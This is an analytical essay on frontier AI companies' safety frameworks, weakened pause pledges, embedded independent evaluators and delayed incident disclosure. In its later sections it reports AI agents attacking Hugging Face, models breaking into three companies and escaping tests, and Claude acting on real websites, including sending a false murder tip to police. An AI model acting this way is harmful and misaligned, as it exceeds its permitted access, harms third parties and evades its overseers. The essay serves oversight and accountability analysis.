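The promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. Twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Publishing a framework was the simplest of these commitments, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one.

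Publishing a framework does not prove that a company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) concludes that whether companies follow their frameworks "often remains unclear" and argues for using outside reviewers. G42 and Anthropic had already promised to hire them. Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a model without judging whether the approval was justified.

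### Three revised frameworks

Companies can also stay within their published commitments by revising them, as xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did while SaferAI was preparing its study. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the wording.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts would test its safeguards; it would notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may" show outside experts unredacted documents; it "may notify" law enforcement | No clear justification |
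| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | It will update its safety case through further testing; one danger threshold is AI that doubles the pace of AI research | It may update the safety case if it thinks this necessary; the threshold no longer has a number | No clear justification |
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | It would pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough | No promise to pause alone | Long public explanation |

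xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its document, which lowered its scores for outside checks on its safeguards, escalating problems and sharing information. Outsiders can catch a company breaking a promise to do something, but a company that says only that it "may" do something breaks no promise if it doesn't.

Google DeepMind's third version also lets the company consider how much risk a model would add compared with what competitors have already released. The same version no longer names the three councils that used to review such decisions. An unnamed group can therefore approve a model partly because a competitor's model is nearly as dangerous, and readers would not know whom to ask about the decision.

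These revisions may have been sensible, since a doubling of research speed is hard to measure and a company might tighten its internal rules while simplifying the public text. The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind credit for extending its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and in-house use. But neither company published a list of its changes with reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether a change fixed a flaw or weakened a commitment.

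Anthropic gave its reasons at length, and SaferAI's researchers cite this as proof that a company can revise its framework openly. The change was also smaller than it looked, because the published promise to pause already depended on what competitors did. The earlier policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same danger threshold, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

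### What publishing the pledges achieved

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that four leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers accused them of moving the goalposts. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI and that its panel includes several people who share its fears. The institute's grades therefore call for caution, but anyone can verify the missing pledges by comparing the companies' old and current documents.

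Some of the companies cited their competitors, arguing that if one company stops and the others continue, the careful company loses its influence and the public is no safer. The Frontier Model Forum has made a similar point about fixed thresholds. SaferAI's researchers reply that if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard becomes everyone's. The disagreement is largely about whether a pause by one leading company would embarrass the others into following or let them take the lead, and no one has good evidence on that.

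Meanwhile Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a general slowdown or pause, and Hassabis said he would support one. According to the institute, all three made their support conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Nobody specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. The companies had replaced a promise that outsiders could hold them to with a conditional one that may never apply.

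Publishing the commitments may have worked as intended, because it made the retreat visible and therefore damaging to the companies. Without the old texts, SaferAI could not have compared the two versions, and Axios would have had no story. Or publication may have made no difference, since the companies dropped the pledges anyway.

The evidence suggests that publishing commitments made changes to them easier to see but did little to constrain what companies did. Of the four companies that weakened their pledges, only OpenAI got a lower overall grade from the institute than in the previous edition. Neither study identifies a customer, investor or employee that a company lost by revising its framework. Publication did lead Anthropic, though not xAI, to explain its changes, probably because Anthropic recruits people who care about such promises.

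SB 53 now requires companies to explain changes to their published commitments. But it also exposes them to a fine for breaking a firm promise, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer noncommittal words such as "may".

### Is the record of outside pressure remarkable?

Wiblin is more optimistic. He calls the track record of holding AI companies to account "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" people have put into it, and he wants many more people to join in. The table lists seven cases from 2014 to 2026.

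| Pressure | What followed | Time taken | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about DeepMind's ethics board, from 2014 | DeepMind never published the names | – | – |
| Google employees' petition against a council member, 1 April 2019 | Google cancelled the council | 3 days | Another member had just withdrawn |
| Vox article on OpenAI's exit agreements, 17 May 2024 | OpenAI released most former staff | 6 days | None obvious |
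| Requests for Anthropic's trust agreement, from spring 2024 | Anthropic filed it in October 2026 | Over 2 years | The sale of shares |
| Letters against OpenAI's restructuring, April 2025 | The nonprofit kept control | About a month | The attorneys general |
| Campaign for public whistleblowing policies, 30 July 2025 | Anthropic published one in December | Over 4 months | California's new law |
| Criticism of Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | Anthropic promised to revise it | Weeks at most | None obvious |

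Only the Vox article fits Wiblin's claim neatly. Google responded quickly to the petition, but it got rid of the panel instead of improving it. In three of the other cases, the company had a legal or financial reason to act, and the campaigners may have affected only the timing or the details.

The draft bill is a partial success, since Anthropic gave way on the parts that mattered less to it. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and thezvi, in *AI #191*, thought this an improvement on the company's first attempts to explain itself. But Wiblin objects that the promised changes would let states regulate whether a company has an emergency shutdown but not order a shutdown.

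Pressure for transparency takes little effort from the movement as a whole, but it can require large sacrifices from the person who supplies the facts. Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. Newspapers also spent months on some of the stories in this record.

Wiblin's better argument is that models are improving quickly and legislators are slow, while public anger can reach a company within days. Public anger works that fast only if people outside the company know what there is to be angry about.

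### Why documents were no longer enough

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during security tests, according to news reports that Shapira (2026) links to in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*. Both companies had detailed public frameworks, but nobody could have learned from them that the models were getting out.

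David Duvenaud, who used to lead an Anthropic team that tested models for misaligned behaviour, said in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) that companies should not be "grading their own homework". He added that OpenAI had not disclosed all its incidents. Two months later, California put the number at 80.

In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Altman then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. This arrangement, known as embedded evaluation, resembles the use of resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

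On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what it would take for the public to believe the results. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), was later signed by over 100 more. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Kokotajlo were among the signatories. They asked every leading company to accept five conditions:

- Evaluators control what they write. They have no other significant business with the company, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
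- The company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to limited redaction, and can speak directly to the company's board and other oversight bodies.
- The company does not retaliate, for example with lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with employees.

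The third condition is the most relevant to governance. An evaluator who can communicate directly with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trustees could give them an account other than management's and learn whether they had asked for one.

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares the letter with three others from July to October 2026, including one to the US government from 1,386 employees of AI companies. All four groups wanted independent oversight, but few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier, whose organisation helped to produce one of the letters, regrets how little the groups had coordinated.

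Two METR researchers and Greenblatt, then at Redwood, had already shown what access could provide when they investigated at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that their visit was planned for two days but grew to six days over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. Someone reading only a published report could not have noticed those gaps or asked OpenAI to fill them.

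OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the investigators' report, and its feedback led them to change some of the emphasis and tone. The investigators said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they had considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. Outside researchers have since also reviewed how companies monitor their own AI agents.

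### What the companies agreed to

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that their promises included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord did not specify how the evaluations would work, so each company negotiated its own terms.

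Amodei and OpenAI had both publicly accepted that evaluators should control their findings. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. That risk is real, but the facts a company most wants to protect may be the ones readers need to judge how dangerous a model is.

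Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. It had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

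OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the move to political pressure. California sued OpenAI the same day, but the suit can hardly have prompted the agreements, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November. The table compares the agreements' terms with the letter's conditions.

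| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independence | Apollo Research draws its own conclusions; OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Several organisations | Four, each with its own subject |
| Transparency | Apollo may explain the limits on its work; Transluce may not publish results about models used only in-house |
| No retaliation | A process for settling disputes |
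| Access equal to senior staff | Selected models, data and code; conversations mainly with approved staff; no access to the company's Slack messages |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may tell readers so, which is useful because it at least shows them where to look.

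Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor who can talk freely only to people the company has picked will miss some of those blind spots. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) makes the same complaint more harshly, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over another matter. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

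The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces shared board members and funders among the groups behind the September letter. Many of these groups grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. One signatory, Page Hedley, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Qualified evaluators with no such connections would be hard to find, and the letter does ask evaluators to disclose conflicts. But a company that chooses from a small group of organisations that know one another has more influence over its evaluators than it would if they were fully independent.

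The weakest case is Goodfire, whose main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He still welcomes the four projects because nobody forced OpenAI to start them. He mainly objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

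The White House and Seoul studies had the same gap. Transluce may come closest to filling it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment in early 2027 that includes information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. If Transluce can publish what it learns, outsiders will get an account of those decisions from someone other than OpenAI.

### Incidents disclosed late

Evaluators on a short visit will not see most of what goes wrong, so the public still relies on companies to report their own failures. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the harm to be minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

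It had volunteered all this, but was criticised for taking too long. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

If Anthropic did not know about the tip until the autumn, its monitoring was slow. If it knew and waited so that it could put several incidents into one report, the police had more reason to complain, because they were running a murder inquiry in the meantime. Anthropic had also published its report on the three break-ins at the end of July, so it was already looking for this kind of behaviour. Still, it disclosed more than the law required, since a spam tip is far below SB 53's threshold for a critical safety incident, and a company criticised for disclosing late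 may conclude that it should have kept quiet.

That October, more than 400 researchers in AI and cybersecurity, from about thirty countries, asked for a system that would not depend on a company's goodwill. elDiarioAR's *Más de 400 científicos denuncian la "negligencia" de los laboratorios de IA* sets out their three demands. Developers should hold models that can launch cyberattacks in high-security containment, disconnected from the internet. An international body should set safety protocols for research on advanced AI and keep a register of containment failures. Companies should have to report those failures to the body, which would make them public.

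The register would give outsiders much more than California's anonymised yearly summary of incidents. It would name companies and give dates, so a reader could compare an incident with what the company was telling the public about its oversight that month. Immediate publication could expose a weakness that others might exploit, which is presumably why the researchers would have reports go to the body first. A register would not have helped with the Philadelphia tip until Anthropic noticed it.
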